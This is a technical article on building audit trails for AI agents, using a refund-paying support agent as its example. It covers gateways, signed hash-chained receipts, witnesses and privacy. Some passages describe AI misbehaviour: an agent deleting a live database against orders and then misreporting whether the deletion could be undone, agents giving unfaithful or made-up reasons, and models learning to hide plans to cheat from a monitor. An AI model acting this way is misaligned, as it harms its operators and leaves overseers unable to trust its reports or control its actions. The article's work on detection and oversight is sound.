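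A trace has problems as audit evidence beyond the missing amount. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money, and the conventions list fields that should be available when software decides which spans to keep. A 10% sample is fine for measuring delays, but it probably won't include the one refund that a reviewer asks about. Developers can also install a hook that changes messages before the software stores them, which is useful for removing card numbers but means the stored text may not be what the model read. The provider's name is the recording software's best guess, since the same interface can serve several companies' models.

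Approvals are the biggest omission. Shah and Kathrotia cite a replay of recorded agent runs from two research benchmarks, whose logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. A monitor applying general rules to those logs caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because it couldn't identify the actions a person had approved.

### What recording at the gateway costs

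The most detailed measurements come from Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*. Their tool, Aegis, combines a recorder in the harness with a gateway. (*Attestation is All You Need* gives its unrelated tool the same name.) A call goes through these steps:

1. Code inside the harness intercepts the model's tool call, pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway.
2. The gateway pulls every piece of text out of the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep.
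3. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as database commands hidden in an input.
4. It checks the call against the organization's own rules and answers allow, block or pending.
5. If the answer is pending, a person looks at the call. The harness checks for a reply every two seconds and gives up after five minutes. (The shop's supervisor took nine.)

The gateway signs a record of each decision and adds it to a hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the calls took less than 23.1 milliseconds. The gateway ran on a local deployment, so anyone whose gateway is in another data center would have to add the network delay. Nian and colleagues present signing and storing the record as part of the same path, but they don't mention either step when they describe the timing.

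Other projects report much smaller numbers, mostly because they timed less of the work. Microsoft timed only the policy check. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the time for all its checks on a request with one tool call, measured on one laptop. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts the gateway in the operating system's kernel and can use a language model to flag calls that look dangerous. Shah and Kathrotia timed the code that checks one tool call and writes its record.

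| System | What the timing covers | Added time per call |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Interception, trip to the gateway and back, pattern scan, rules | 8.3 ms (median) |
| Microsoft | Policy check | under 0.1 ms for 99% of calls |
| ATI | All checks, mostly verifying signatures | 0.17 ms (average) |
| Governed MCP | Checks without a language model | 0.011 ms |
| Governed MCP | Checks with a language model | about 358 ms |
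| Shah and Kathrotia | Checking and recording one tool call | 0.022 ms (median) |

All of these except the language-model check are negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. But the fastest figure, from *Governed MCP*, is for a design that doesn't save each decision to disk immediately. *Governed MCP* estimates that doing so would add about one millisecond. Without it, a crash may erase the most recent records, which are likely to be the ones an investigator wants. A shop that pays refunds can easily accept the extra millisecond.

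Yuan and colleagues also tested Aegis on 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls. It blocked all the attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of the harmless calls, or 1.2%. Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks from published techniques and wrote the patterns that Aegis looks for, so the test shows that the interception works and that the patterns catch the attacks they were written for. It can't show how well Aegis would do against someone who has read the 22 patterns, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss new variants. Even if the 48 were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

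All six false alarms came from legitimate database queries that contained the word OR. The shop's refund tool takes an order number and an amount, so it might cause almost no false alarms. But an agent could split a €340 refund into two of €170 without using any suspicious text. The rules in Aegis check the contents of individual calls, so both refunds would probably go through unless the shop added a way to total the refunds for each order.

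A complete record matters more for an audit trail, and blocking 48 attacks doesn't show that the record is complete. Aegis doesn't cover calls that bypass its code in the harness. Nobody has yet published the kind of count for Aegis that *Mandato* proposes.

### What happens between the tool calls

A gateway could record every call perfectly and still not show where a run went wrong. Shah and Kathrotia of Google argue that many serious failures occur when the harness moves information, for example when it shortens a long conversation.

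A model can read only so much text at once, so in a long run the harness replaces older messages with a summary, which is called **compaction**. For example, a customer might write early on, "If the parcel turns up by Friday, I don't want the refund." The summary keeps the order number and the complaint but drops that condition, and the agent pays the refund on Wednesday. The gateway's record shows nothing wrong. A reviewer who reads the original conversation will conclude that the agent ignored the customer, although the condition was no longer in the model's input.

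Compaction, which summarizes an agent's earlier context, probably often loses information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite in which it preserved, on average, only 17% of users' constraints. Copying the constraints into a separate list before summarizing preserved most of them. To make the loss visible, the harness should record what each summary kept and dropped, with a pointer to the full text. Software can search a summary for an order number, but checking whether a reworded condition survived takes another model call, and that model can be wrong too.

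Some agents store notes for later conversations. A customer might write, "Your colleague told me my refunds don't need approval," and the harness might save this and later condense it to "Refunds for this customer don't need approval." The claim has lost its source and now reads like a rule of the shop. Shah and Kathrotia call this authority collapse, and they cite a benchmark in which it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory systems and models. Labeling each note with how much authority its source had eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. Each memory record therefore needs the note's source and label, and the shop has to keep the original conversation for as long as it keeps the note.

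If the support agent hands refunds to a sub-agent, it passes on a task and some of its context. A record made only by the sub-agent shows the support agent's request but may not show that a customer's message prompted it. For each handoff, the harness should record the task, the sources of the information passed along, the permissions granted, and the result returned. Software can then check that the sub-agent received no more permission than the support agent had. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which errors spread further as chains of agents grew longer, and in which blind retries repeated the errors.

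Even a complete copy of the text sent to the model may not show everything that affected its decision. Servers that run language models often keep intermediate calculations from earlier text to save time, and these may stay on the server after a harness cancels a step and rolls back. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open models in which these calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the canceled text was no longer in the request. A company that rents its model from another company may be unable to check for this, in which case its harness can only record that the check wasn't possible.

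Shah and Kathrotia compared three kinds of record on 240 constructed runs, half of them with a planted fault. OpenTelemetry-style spans revealed 28 of the 120 faults and led to false alarms on 42 of the 120 clean runs, because approved actions looked unapproved. A log of tool calls alone revealed 20 faults, and Shah and Kathrotia's own records revealed 118, both without false alarms. But the planted faults were of the kinds that their records were built to expose, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice, and they have not yet tested the method on live agents.

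Their test of which fields matter is more informative. With the full records, they could find the step where a fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs. Without the links from each piece of text to its source, this fell to 48.3%. A team that can add only one thing to its log of tool calls should probably add those links.

These records take up little storage. Shah and Kathrotia use a figure of 512 bytes per event, which they take from another recording system. At that size, a run with 1,000 events produces about half a megabyte of records, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. The shop's short refund conversations might have a dozen events each, or about 6 kilobytes, so 10,000 a day would produce about 60 megabytes.

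These figures assume that each record holds hashes and pointers while the conversation is stored elsewhere. Agents that work from screenshots need far more space. The harness has to keep the screenshots because it can't retrieve the earlier version of a web page that has changed, and 1,000 steps can take up hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes.

### Are the agent's stated reasons evidence?

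Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and most will explain an action when asked. A reviewer can't establish a model's motive from these accounts alone, because a model can write a sensible reason, such as "The parcel is lost, so the customer is due a full refund", that had little to do with what it did.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer to the one it pointed to, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. They also trained a model on tasks where a planted shortcut earned a reward for wrong answers. The model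 learned to take the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned the shortcut less than 2% of the time.

In the shop, the "hint" could be a customer's remark that a colleague had already promised the money. The agent might pay because of that remark but record only that the parcel was lost.

The size of the problem depends a lot on how researchers measure it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, without planting hints. They looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both questions and argued for it each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, even though the Claude model had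 left three-quarters of its hints unmentioned in the hint experiment. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may differ in either direction. The hint experiment is more relevant to an auditor, though, because customers do try to influence support agents.

### When agents misreport what they did

An agent's after-the-fact report can be wrong about plain facts as well as motives. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then said the deletion couldn't be undone, yet Lemkin was able to restore the data.

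The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". Many people repeated this as an explanation, but it is no better supported than the agent's claim about restoring the data. The state of the database is evidence that the deletion happened, and the successful restore is evidence that the agent was wrong about whether it could be undone. There is no comparable evidence that the agent panicked, and the word may just be the sort of thing people write after an accident.

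Omissions are harder to spot than false statements. The shop's agent might write "Your refund is on its way" and leave out that the payment company never answered. A reviewer with only the agent's report has no reason to look further. The execution record would show the outcome as "unknown".

### Why keep the stated reasons anyway

It would also be a mistake to discard the agent's account, because it sometimes contains an admission that appears nowhere else in the record. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), one model monitored another that was cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and about 60% when it had only the actions. The researchers also found that penalizing the model for openly planning to cheat could teach it to cheat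 without writing down the plan. An organization that trains its agent to produce reassuring explanations may therefore lose a useful source of leads.

There is a more ordinary reason too. The supervisor may have relied on the agent's explanation when approving the refund, which makes the explanation part of what happened, whether or not it was true. The gateway could store it like this:

```json
"agent_statement": {
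  "status": "unverified_claim",
  "written_by": "example-model-2026-08",
  "written": "before_action",
  "shown_to": "supervisor-12",
  "text": "The courier's website confirms that the parcel is lost."
}
```

The shop's agent has only three tools, and none of them can open the courier's website. Unless that information was in the customer's account or messages, the agent made it up, and the supervisor approved €340 based on it. The reviewer can discover this only by comparing the statement with the independent record of tool calls. Because the agent can make things up, the software that checks the €200 rule should never read this field. Even if the model writes "approved by supervisor" here, the `approval` field must stay `null` until the gateway receives the supervisor's approval.

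## What do signatures and hash chains prove about a record?

An administrator with access to the gateway's database could change an `approval` field from `null` to `supervisor-12`. Signatures and hash chains let a reviewer detect this change, as long as the administrator doesn't have the signing key. They are much less reliable for detecting missing records, and they can't reveal that a record was false when the gateway wrote it.

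In most receipt formats, the software puts each record into a standard form, signs it, and places its hash in the next record. A reviewer then checks the result with a public key obtained from outside the record.

### Putting the record into one form

Software can write the same JSON data in many ways. These two lines mean the same thing:

```json
{"order": "A-1029", "amount_eur": 340}
{"amount_eur":340,"order":"A-1029"}
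```

Their bytes differ, so their hashes and signatures differ too. If the shop's database returned the fields in another order, a genuine record would look altered. RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, prevents this by allowing only one form, with sorted keys, no spare spaces, and a single way to write each number and character. The lower line is in that form. The shop can still store and send the record in any layout, because the signer and the reviewer each compute the canonical form.

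Software can easily get the details wrong. Python's standard library writes 340.0 as `340.0`, but RFC 8785 requires `340`. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) bans floating-point numbers from hashed content because common Python, Go and Java libraries write some of them differently. Under this rule, the shop would record €340.50 as text or as a whole number of cents. *The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) includes a test record with accented letters and a euro sign. RFC 8785 leaves these characters unchanged, but some software replaces the euro sign with `\u20ac`, which changes the hash.

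Most mistakes of this kind cause false alarms. A checker that is too lenient is more dangerous, and Sahu (2026) warns in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* that it may accept two different receipts as the same one.

### Three receipts from the refund

Ed25519 is a common signature method with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures. The gateway keeps the private key and does the following for each record, where C stands for the canonical form:

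```
signature of record n = Sign(private key, C(record n without its signature))
link in record n+1    = SHA-256(C(record n with its signature))
```

The gateway adds the link to a record before signing it, so the signature also covers the link. Farley and Sharif both compute links this way.

Suppose the three receipts from the €340 refund make up a whole chain:

| Receipt | What it records | Link to previous receipt | Signature | Its own hash |
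|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dec-0411` | Refund held | none | `6c0d...` | `91c4...` |
| `dec-0412` | Refund approved | `91c4...` | `b31f...` | `d85a...` |
| `exe-0413` | Refund paid | `d85a...` | `7e42...` | `3b6e...` |

A reviewer who has the gateway's public key can check the chain on a laptop with no network connection. The reviewer recomputes the canonical form of each receipt, checks the signature, and compares each receipt's hash with the link in the next one. (Farley recommends that checkers reject receipts more than a day old when an agent presents one as a current permission. An auditor has to turn that limit off, or every receipt from September will fail.)

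Suppose an administrator without the private key changes `supervisor-12` to `supervisor-30` in the approval receipt. The receipt's signature no longer matches its content. Its hash is also no longer `d85a...`, so the link in the payment receipt fails. Sahu's draft includes a test of this kind. It replaces the user "alice" with "mallory" in the first of two chained receipts, and a correct checker reports a bad signature on line 1 and a broken link on line 2.

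If the administrator deletes the approval receipt instead, both remaining signatures are still valid. But the link in the payment receipt, `d85a...`, doesn't match the hash of the hold receipt, `91c4...`, so something is missing between them. The hashes don't show how many receipts are gone. Sirkkavaara's format can solve this by including a running number in the signed content of each receipt.

A broken hash chain doesn't prove that anyone acted in bad faith. Sharif tells checkers to flag any broken chain as tampered with, but also lists crashes and storage faults among the causes.

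If the administrator deletes the payment receipt, the hold and approval receipts still have valid signatures, and the link between them is intact. Neither shows that a later receipt existed, so the reviewer sees an approved refund and no evidence that money moved. This kind of deletion is called truncation. Farley points out that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. The administrator could also delete the approval and payment receipts together, which would make it look as if the supervisor never answered.

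Entire chains can disappear the same way. Sharif's format starts a new chain for every session, so deleting all the receipts from one session doesn't break any links in the other chains.

All of this assumes that the person making the changes doesn't have the private key, but the shop has access to it because it runs the gateway that holds it. The shop could change the approver, re-sign the approval receipt, put its new hash in the payment receipt and re-sign that too, and every check would pass. A chain that never leaves the shop therefore protects its records against outsiders and most employees, but gives a customer or regulator very little protection against the shop itself.

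Receipts are more useful once someone outside the shop has a copy. If a customer keeps the approval receipt and the shop later produces a different version, the customer can show that the shop's key signed both.

### How a reviewer can notice a missing ending

To detect truncation, the reviewer needs to know how long the chain was and what its final hash was. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, defines a separate signed object for this, called a checkpoint. The shop's would look like this:

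```json
{"spec": "noa.checkpoint/0.1",
 "chain": "run-7731",
 "highestSeq": 2,
 "headHash": "sha256:3b6e...",
 "ts": "2026-09-03T14:02:12Z",
 "sig": {"alg": "ed25519", "kid": "refund-gateway", "value": "Xk9v..."}}
```

Numbering starts at 0, so a highest number of 2 means there are three receipts. A reviewer who has this checkpoint but only two receipts knows that something is wrong.

Sharif and Sirkkavaara put a similar total in a closing record. In Sharif's format the closing record is recommended but not required, and monitoring software should write a substitute if a run ends without one. An operator can therefore cut off the end of a chain, including the closing record, and make what remains look like the trail of an agent that crashed.

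A checkpoint helps only if it is stored where the operator can't change it. If the shop keeps it next to the receipts, whoever deletes the payment receipt can delete the checkpoint too. The shop could also sign a new checkpoint that gives the total as two.

According to Toraman, a chain that doesn't match its checkpoint may have grown since the checkpoint, which is fine as long as the old final receipt is still in its old position. Otherwise the cause may be a deletion, a second history or a mistake by the signer, and the comparison can't show which. A checkpoint that the reviewer can't authenticate supports no conclusion, because anyone could make one up and accuse the shop of hiding records. Toraman reports that all the existing verifiers for the format wrongly treat a problem with the checkpoint as a fault in the chain.

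#### Witnesses

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and writes one line per action, each with the hash of the line before. Anyone can check the chain without a key. But an operator who deletes a day's records can recompute the later hashes, and the file will look consistent again. The package can work with a witness, a party outside the operator's control that stores the chain's length and latest hash. If the witness stored these before the deletion, the change is detectable.

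The witness never needs to see the records, so the arrangement takes few resources and reveals little about customers. The witness must be independent, because one run by the shop would give the shop's customers no assurance. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument is still correct, and Sahu and Toraman also conclude that a chain alone can't show that records are missing from its end.

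How often the witness gets an update matters too. Kuan cites an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days, or roughly 147 an hour. With hourly updates, an operator could drop or rewrite up to about 147 records before the witness received the next hash. The shop has far fewer large refunds, so it could send an update after each one.

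#### Timestamps

A timestamp service signs a hash together with the time, which shows that the hashed data existed by then. This makes it harder to backdate a receipt. Sharif estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends sending requests in batches.

Sirkkavaara argues that timestamping the running count closes the last gap, where an operator removes both the end of the chain and its closing record. That claim seems too strong, because the service returns its signed timestamp to the shop, which can withhold it along with the missing receipts unless somebody else keeps a copy. Sirkkavaara also notes that anyone can run an ordinary timestamp service, so the reviewer should check that the shop isn't running this one.

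### Public logs: Rekor and SCITT

A transparency log is a list that anyone with access can check. Its operator can add entries but can't change or delete them without being caught. Rekor is a public transparency log run by Sigstore, a Linux Foundation project for signing software. Farley describes a proof of concept that submits agent receipts to Rekor, which returns evidence that each receipt existed at a certain time.

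Logs of this kind usually store their entries in a Merkle tree. The log hashes its entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. To show that one receipt is among a million entries, the log has to supply only about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The IETF's *COSE Receipts* (2024), a draft that has since become RFC 9942, covers two kinds of proof. A proof of inclusion shows that an entry is in the log. A proof of consistency shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier date, without changing the old ones.

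Neither proof shows that the shop submitted every receipt. If it sends Rekor the hold and approval receipts but not the payment receipt, the log will work correctly but won't contain the payment. Submitting checkpoints would be better. Once a public log contains a checkpoint with a total of three receipts, a reviewer who knows to look there can tell that a two-receipt chain is incomplete.

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a more general design, intended for supply chains of any kind. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes services that make signed statements transparent. The IETF published it in June 2026 as a standards-track document, which gives it a much higher standing than any of the agent receipt drafts. Toraman's draft explains how to register an agent's receipt with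 such a service. (SCITT also uses the word "receipt" for the service's proof of registration, which is separate from the agent's receipt.) Toraman says the draft's reference software doesn't yet produce all the fields that registration needs.

### Showing different histories to different reviewers

Suppose the shop wants to tell its auditor that a supervisor approved the €340 refund, but tell its insurer that the agent paid it by mistake without approval. It can sign two versions of the chain, one with `supervisor-12` in the approval field and one with `null`. Each version has valid signatures and unbroken links, and each can have its own checkpoint.

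The auditor and insurer could discover this by comparing final hashes for `run-7731`, without showing each other any customer data. But they would need to know about each other and have a reason to compare, and often they won't.

A shared public log makes the comparison easier, but someone still has to do it. Toraman points out that a reviewer who checks a proof of registration offline can't rule out that the shop also registered a conflicting history. That would take consistency proofs and someone to monitor the log, and Toraman's draft specifies neither. A dishonest log operator could also show different logs to different people. *AGTP-LOG* (2026) is an Internet-Draft in which the platform that operates the log signs the entries. It would have platforms act as witnesses for one another, but leaves the definition of witnesses and monitors to a later revision. Farley also leaves split histories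 out of scope. For now, reviewers worried about split histories should arrange to compare hashes themselves.

### Where the public key comes from

Someone could forge all three refund receipts by creating a new pair of keys, signing the receipts with the private key, and putting the public key inside each one. A checker that uses that public key will report that every signature is valid, but this shows only that whoever wrote the receipts also signed them.

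Farley calls this kind of signature "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance. The draft bans checkers from relying on such a key unless an independent source confirms it, a rule Farley added after a public test of an earlier revision found the problem. Checkers should instead get the key from a file the reviewer has already set up, or from the issuer's website over an authenticated connection.

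Sahu's format puts the public key in every receipt but requires the reviewer to compare it with a key obtained through another channel. This is safe if the reviewer makes the comparison, but a programmer in a hurry might skip it, and verification would still appear to work.

Gomes Marques adds a fingerprint of the signing key to the signed content, to detect when someone swaps the key in the public directory. This probably helps less than it seems to, because existing receipts would already fail the signature check under a swapped key, and a forger who signs new ones can include the new key's fingerprint.

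The shop may replace the gateway's key before the reviewer arrives, so it must keep publishing the public key it used in September. If someone steals the private key, every receipt signed with it becomes suspect, though a hash that a witness stored before the theft still shows which receipts existed then. For new systems, Farley recommends ML-DSA-65, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, but still requires all software to support Ed25519. The recommendation seems sensible for records that may need to remain trustworthy for years.

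### Why a valid signature doesn't make a record true

If a bug makes the gateway write `approved_by_person` when a request times out, the gateway will sign that false entry. If the supervisor leaves a computer unlocked and a colleague clicks "approve", the receipt will still show the supervisor's name. The receipt's timestamp comes from the gateway's clock, which may be wrong.

According to Toraman, a receipt doesn't establish that the agent behaved correctly, that its inputs were true, that a named person authorized this exact action beforehand, or that the intended effect occurred. A reviewer has to look elsewhere for evidence of each, such as in the payment company's books.

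A signature from someone else can strengthen a claim. For example, the supervisor could sign the approval with a personal key, and the gateway could include that signature in its receipt. Under Farley's rules, this counts as independent only if the reviewer gets the supervisor's key from outside the receipt and establishes that the gateway's operator doesn't control it. Using a different key isn't enough to make the signature independent, since the shop could create a key for each supervisor and keep them all on the same server. The shop's auditor would probably want the key kept on a device only the supervisor can use.

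### Microsoft's tutorial and the problem of compatibility

Microsoft's developer tutorial *Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts* uses software that checks each tool call against a policy, signs a receipt with Ed25519, and links it to the previous receipt. In the example, an agent reads two files and then tries to delete a third, which the policy forbids. The command-line checker reports that all three receipts are in order.

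The tutorial states that deleting a receipt breaks the chain because the next receipt links to it, but nothing links to the last receipt. In Microsoft's example, the last receipt records a refused deletion. If someone removes it, the two remaining receipts should pass verification, and the reviewer will see an agent that only read files. The tutorial doesn't mention checkpoints or witnesses.

The public key may also be a problem. The tutorial's command takes only the file of receipts, and the tutorial describes no other source for the key, so it presumably comes from the receipts themselves. Farley's equivalent command takes the key as a separate file.

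Microsoft says it based the design of its signed receipts on Farley's draft, but the two link receipts differently. Microsoft hashes the previous receipt's content without its signature, while Farley hashes the whole signed receipt. If the shop replaces its key and signs the approval receipt again with the new one, the link in the payment receipt still holds under Microsoft's rule but breaks under Farley's, so the reviewer can see that something happened. Gomes Marques deliberately makes the same choice as Microsoft, arguing that a chain exists to protect what was signed and that the signature is checked separately.

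Both methods detect changes to the content, so the choice affects compatibility more than security. A checker built for one will report broken links in valid chains from the other. This is a problem for Gomes Marques's draft, which is supposed to be a stricter version of Farley's. Sahu avoids canonicalization for the links by hashing the previous line exactly as the software wrote it. That makes the check simpler, but adding a single space to a stored line will break the chain.

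Farley's earlier revisions contradicted themselves on what a signature covers, and Gomes Marques reports that there is software following each reading. The current revision defines two receipt layouts, with a separate rule for each. An organization that wants reviewers to be able to check its receipts in five years should keep copies of the checking software and the exact revision it follows.

### The competing drafts

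| Author | Company | Intended status | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley | ScopeBlind | Informational | A general decision receipt; strict rules on where keys come from |
| Sharif | CyberSecAI | Standards track | Whole sessions with a start and a close; independent recorders |
| Sahu | kriya native | Informational | Links over the exact stored bytes; no outside service needed |
| Toraman | NordenSoft | Standards track | A route into SCITT logs; precise names for each way a chain can fail |
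| Gomes Marques | Asqav | Informational | Compulsory links and timestamps; a mapping to laws |
| Sirkkavaara | Vaara | Informational | Paired decision and execution receipts; running counts |

All six are individual drafts that will expire in early 2027 unless their authors renew them. "Intended status" is only the status the author hopes for, and the IETF's tracker listed none for Toraman's draft.

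At least five of the six authors work for companies that already have software for their format, so they gain if others adopt it. This doesn't make the drafts wrong. Several state their limits clearly, and Sahu says that signing, chaining and offline checking are not new. But claims about adoption need care. Farley lists 11 implementations, eight of which come from Farley's own organizations. According to the draft, none of the other three issues these receipts. They are Rekor, a policy engine from AWS (Amazon's cloud company), and Microsoft's toolkit, which Farley lists as a reader of receipts.

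The drafts overlap so much that they probably won't all survive. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture leaves the file format open, and Sahu suggests that receipts like these could fill that gap. For a company choosing today, being able to export its records and send checkpoints to someone else probably matters more than which draft it picks.

### Is locked storage enough?

Many organizations could reasonably do without signed receipts. Cloud providers sell storage with a retention lock, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. The shop could send each record there as soon as the gateway writes it, put the account under the control of its finance department or an outside firm, and give the auditor permission to read the records. The staff wouldn't have to manage signing keys or learn a draft format that might soon change.

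Locked storage protects against truncation better than a hash chain alone. The shop can delete the payment record from a chain on its own server without breaking the chain, but it can't delete the record once it is in locked storage. Sharif recommends keeping a locked copy alongside an ordinary searchable database, putting a different party in charge of the locked copy, and regularly comparing the two.

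Chains also make it harder to write records in parallel. Signing and hashing take only about 2 milliseconds per record by Sharif's estimate, but a chain needs its records in a single order. Gomes Marques requires each agent identity to add receipts one at a time, even if it makes several tool calls at once. An organization that runs ten copies of its gateway must either make them take turns adding to one chain or keep ten chains, all of which the witness must track.

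An auditor who relies on locked storage still has to trust the shop if the shop's own administrators can turn off the lock or close the account. Someone also has to confirm how the lock was set up. As with a signed chain, the shop can still leave a record out before it reaches the storage. The lock also doesn't protect copies, so a customer who receives a file by email can't tell whether it matches the locked version without access to the storage.

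Signed receipts are therefore most useful when records pass between organizations that don't trust each other. For example, a company that sells agents to banks might have to satisfy each bank's security team, and Kuan says vendors adopt halo-record because it helps them close deals. Signed receipts also suit places with no reliable network connection, the case Sahu designed for.

For a single shop with one auditor, locked storage that the shop's engineers don't control and the monthly comparison against the payment company's list of refunds are probably enough. If the shop also wants signatures, it can keep its checkpoints in the same storage to prove a chain's length without a separate witness.

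## How can a record protect personal data and still serve as evidence?

A reviewer who wants to know why the agent paid €340 needs the customer's complaint, the account data that `read_account` returned, and the arguments of the payment call. These may contain a home address, a remark about an illness, a password that the customer pasted by mistake, or the shop's contract prices. They may also identify staff, such as the supervisor recorded as `supervisor-12`.

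The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets the shop keep only the personal data it needs. The shop must erase the data once it no longer needs them and any legal minimum retention period has passed, and customers can sometimes demand erasure sooner. Erasure is hard to reconcile with a hash chain, which is designed to reveal deletions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, addresses the same conflict in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). A blockchain is roughly a hash chain with copies held by many parties. The guidelines partly exclude chains that one organization runs for itself, like the shop's, but suggest that their protective measures could help there too. They also reject technical impossibility, such as a chain that doesn't allow deletion,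 as an excuse for breaking the law.

### Four ways to store the sensitive parts

| Design | What a reviewer can check later | What a thief of the records learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full content under access control | Everything the harness captured | Everything the harness captured |
| Redacted content | Whatever the redaction left in | Whatever the redaction missed |
| Plain hashes | Whether a document that someone supplies matches the original | Any value that is easy to guess |
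| Salted commitments | The same, one field at a time, while the salts survive | Very little without the salts |

Full content is most useful to the reviewer, and the shop can limit who reads it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes how the company does this for its most capable models. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags one, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't change. The shop could apply the same rules to its own records, although a data breach would still expose everything.

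Whoever redacts a record has to decide in advance what reviewers won't need. If the harness strips out card numbers, a reviewer can't check that a refund went to the card used for the order. Replacing each number with a consistent label, such as `card-7`, would still allow that check. Free text is harder to redact, because software can recognize a card number by its digits but may well miss "my neighbor Anna takes my parcels while I'm in the hospital."

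### Why a plain hash doesn't hide a guessable value

A good hash function can't be run backward, but someone who has a hash can guess inputs, hash each one and check for a match. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values, so a machine that computes a billion hashes a second can try them all in about a second.

The refund's arguments are no safer. If the shop's order numbers are an "A" followed by four digits, there are 10,000 of them. With 100,000 possible amounts up to €1,000 in whole cents, that again makes a billion combinations. The attacker has to write each guess exactly as the gateway did, but can do so by following the same canonical form that an auditor uses to recompute the hash.

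Background knowledge makes it easier to guess the data behind a hash. *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) and the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that hashing can leave a high risk that someone identifies the original message. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, gives the paper's example of an attacker who knows that the hashes came from one operator's phone numbers. The optional `payload_digest` in Farley's draft pairs an unsalted hash with the input's size in bytes, and knowing the size narrows the search. Plain hashes also reveal repetition, so if fifty receipts contain the same hash of a customer number, they concern the same customer.

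Plain hashes tend to leave short identifiers, which need the most protection, open to guessing. A 300-word complaint is practically impossible to guess from its hash, but hashing it also prevents the reviewer, who needs the text, from reading it.

The shop can prevent this guessing by hashing each value together with a **salt**, a string of random bytes. It must keep the salt secret, because an attacker who has it can include it in every guess. If a 16-byte salt stays secret, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts for each guessed value, and the machine above would need around 10²² years to try them.

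### Disclosing one field at a time

A **commitment** fixes a value without revealing it. The shop can reveal the value later, and anyone can check that it hasn't changed. Farley's draft has an optional "commitment mode" that does this for separate fields of a receipt. Suppose the shop wants to commit to the amount, the approver, the customer's email address and the order number:

1. The gateway generates a fresh random salt for each field, of at least 16 bytes and preferably 32.
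2. It writes each field's name, salt and value as canonical JSON. The draft calls this a leaf.
3. It sorts the leaves by field name and hashes each one.
4. It combines the hashes into a Merkle tree, as public logs do with whole receipts. The single hash at the top is the root.
5. It puts the root in the receipt and signs the receipt. The values and salts stay in a separate private store.

In the formulas below, `||` joins bytes. The first byte prevents anyone from passing off the hash of a pair as the hash of a field.

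```
L0   = SHA-256(0x00 || leaf for amount_eur)
L1   = SHA-256(0x00 || leaf for approver)
L2   = SHA-256(0x00 || leaf for customer_email)
L3   = SHA-256(0x00 || leaf for order)

N01  = SHA-256(0x01 || L0 || L1)
N23  = SHA-256(0x01 || L2 || L3)
root = SHA-256(0x01 || N01 || N23)
```

To prove the amount to an insurer, the shop sends this, with the salt and hashes shortened:

```json
{"name": "amount_eur", "value": 340, "salt": "q7Zt...",
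 "proof": {"index": 0, "tree_size": 4,
           "siblings": ["L1: 4be0...", "N23: a913..."]}}
```

The labels `L1` and `N23` are for readability, and a real proof has only the hashes. The insurer computes L0 from the name, salt and value, combines it with L1 to get N01, and combines that with N23 to get the root. If the result matches the root in the signed receipt, the gateway committed to €340 when it signed. The insurer also learns that three other fields exist, but can't guess their values from the hashes. Including the name in each leaf stops the shop from presenting, say, the amount requested as the amount approved.

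An auditor checking the €200 rule needs to see more fields than the insurer does. If the gateway also commits to the approval time, the shop can disclose the time, amount and approver while withholding the email address. But the shop chooses what to reveal, and the proof shows only how many fields are hidden, not their names. The auditor should therefore agree on a list of fields with the shop beforehand and treat a refusal to disclose any of them as missing evidence.

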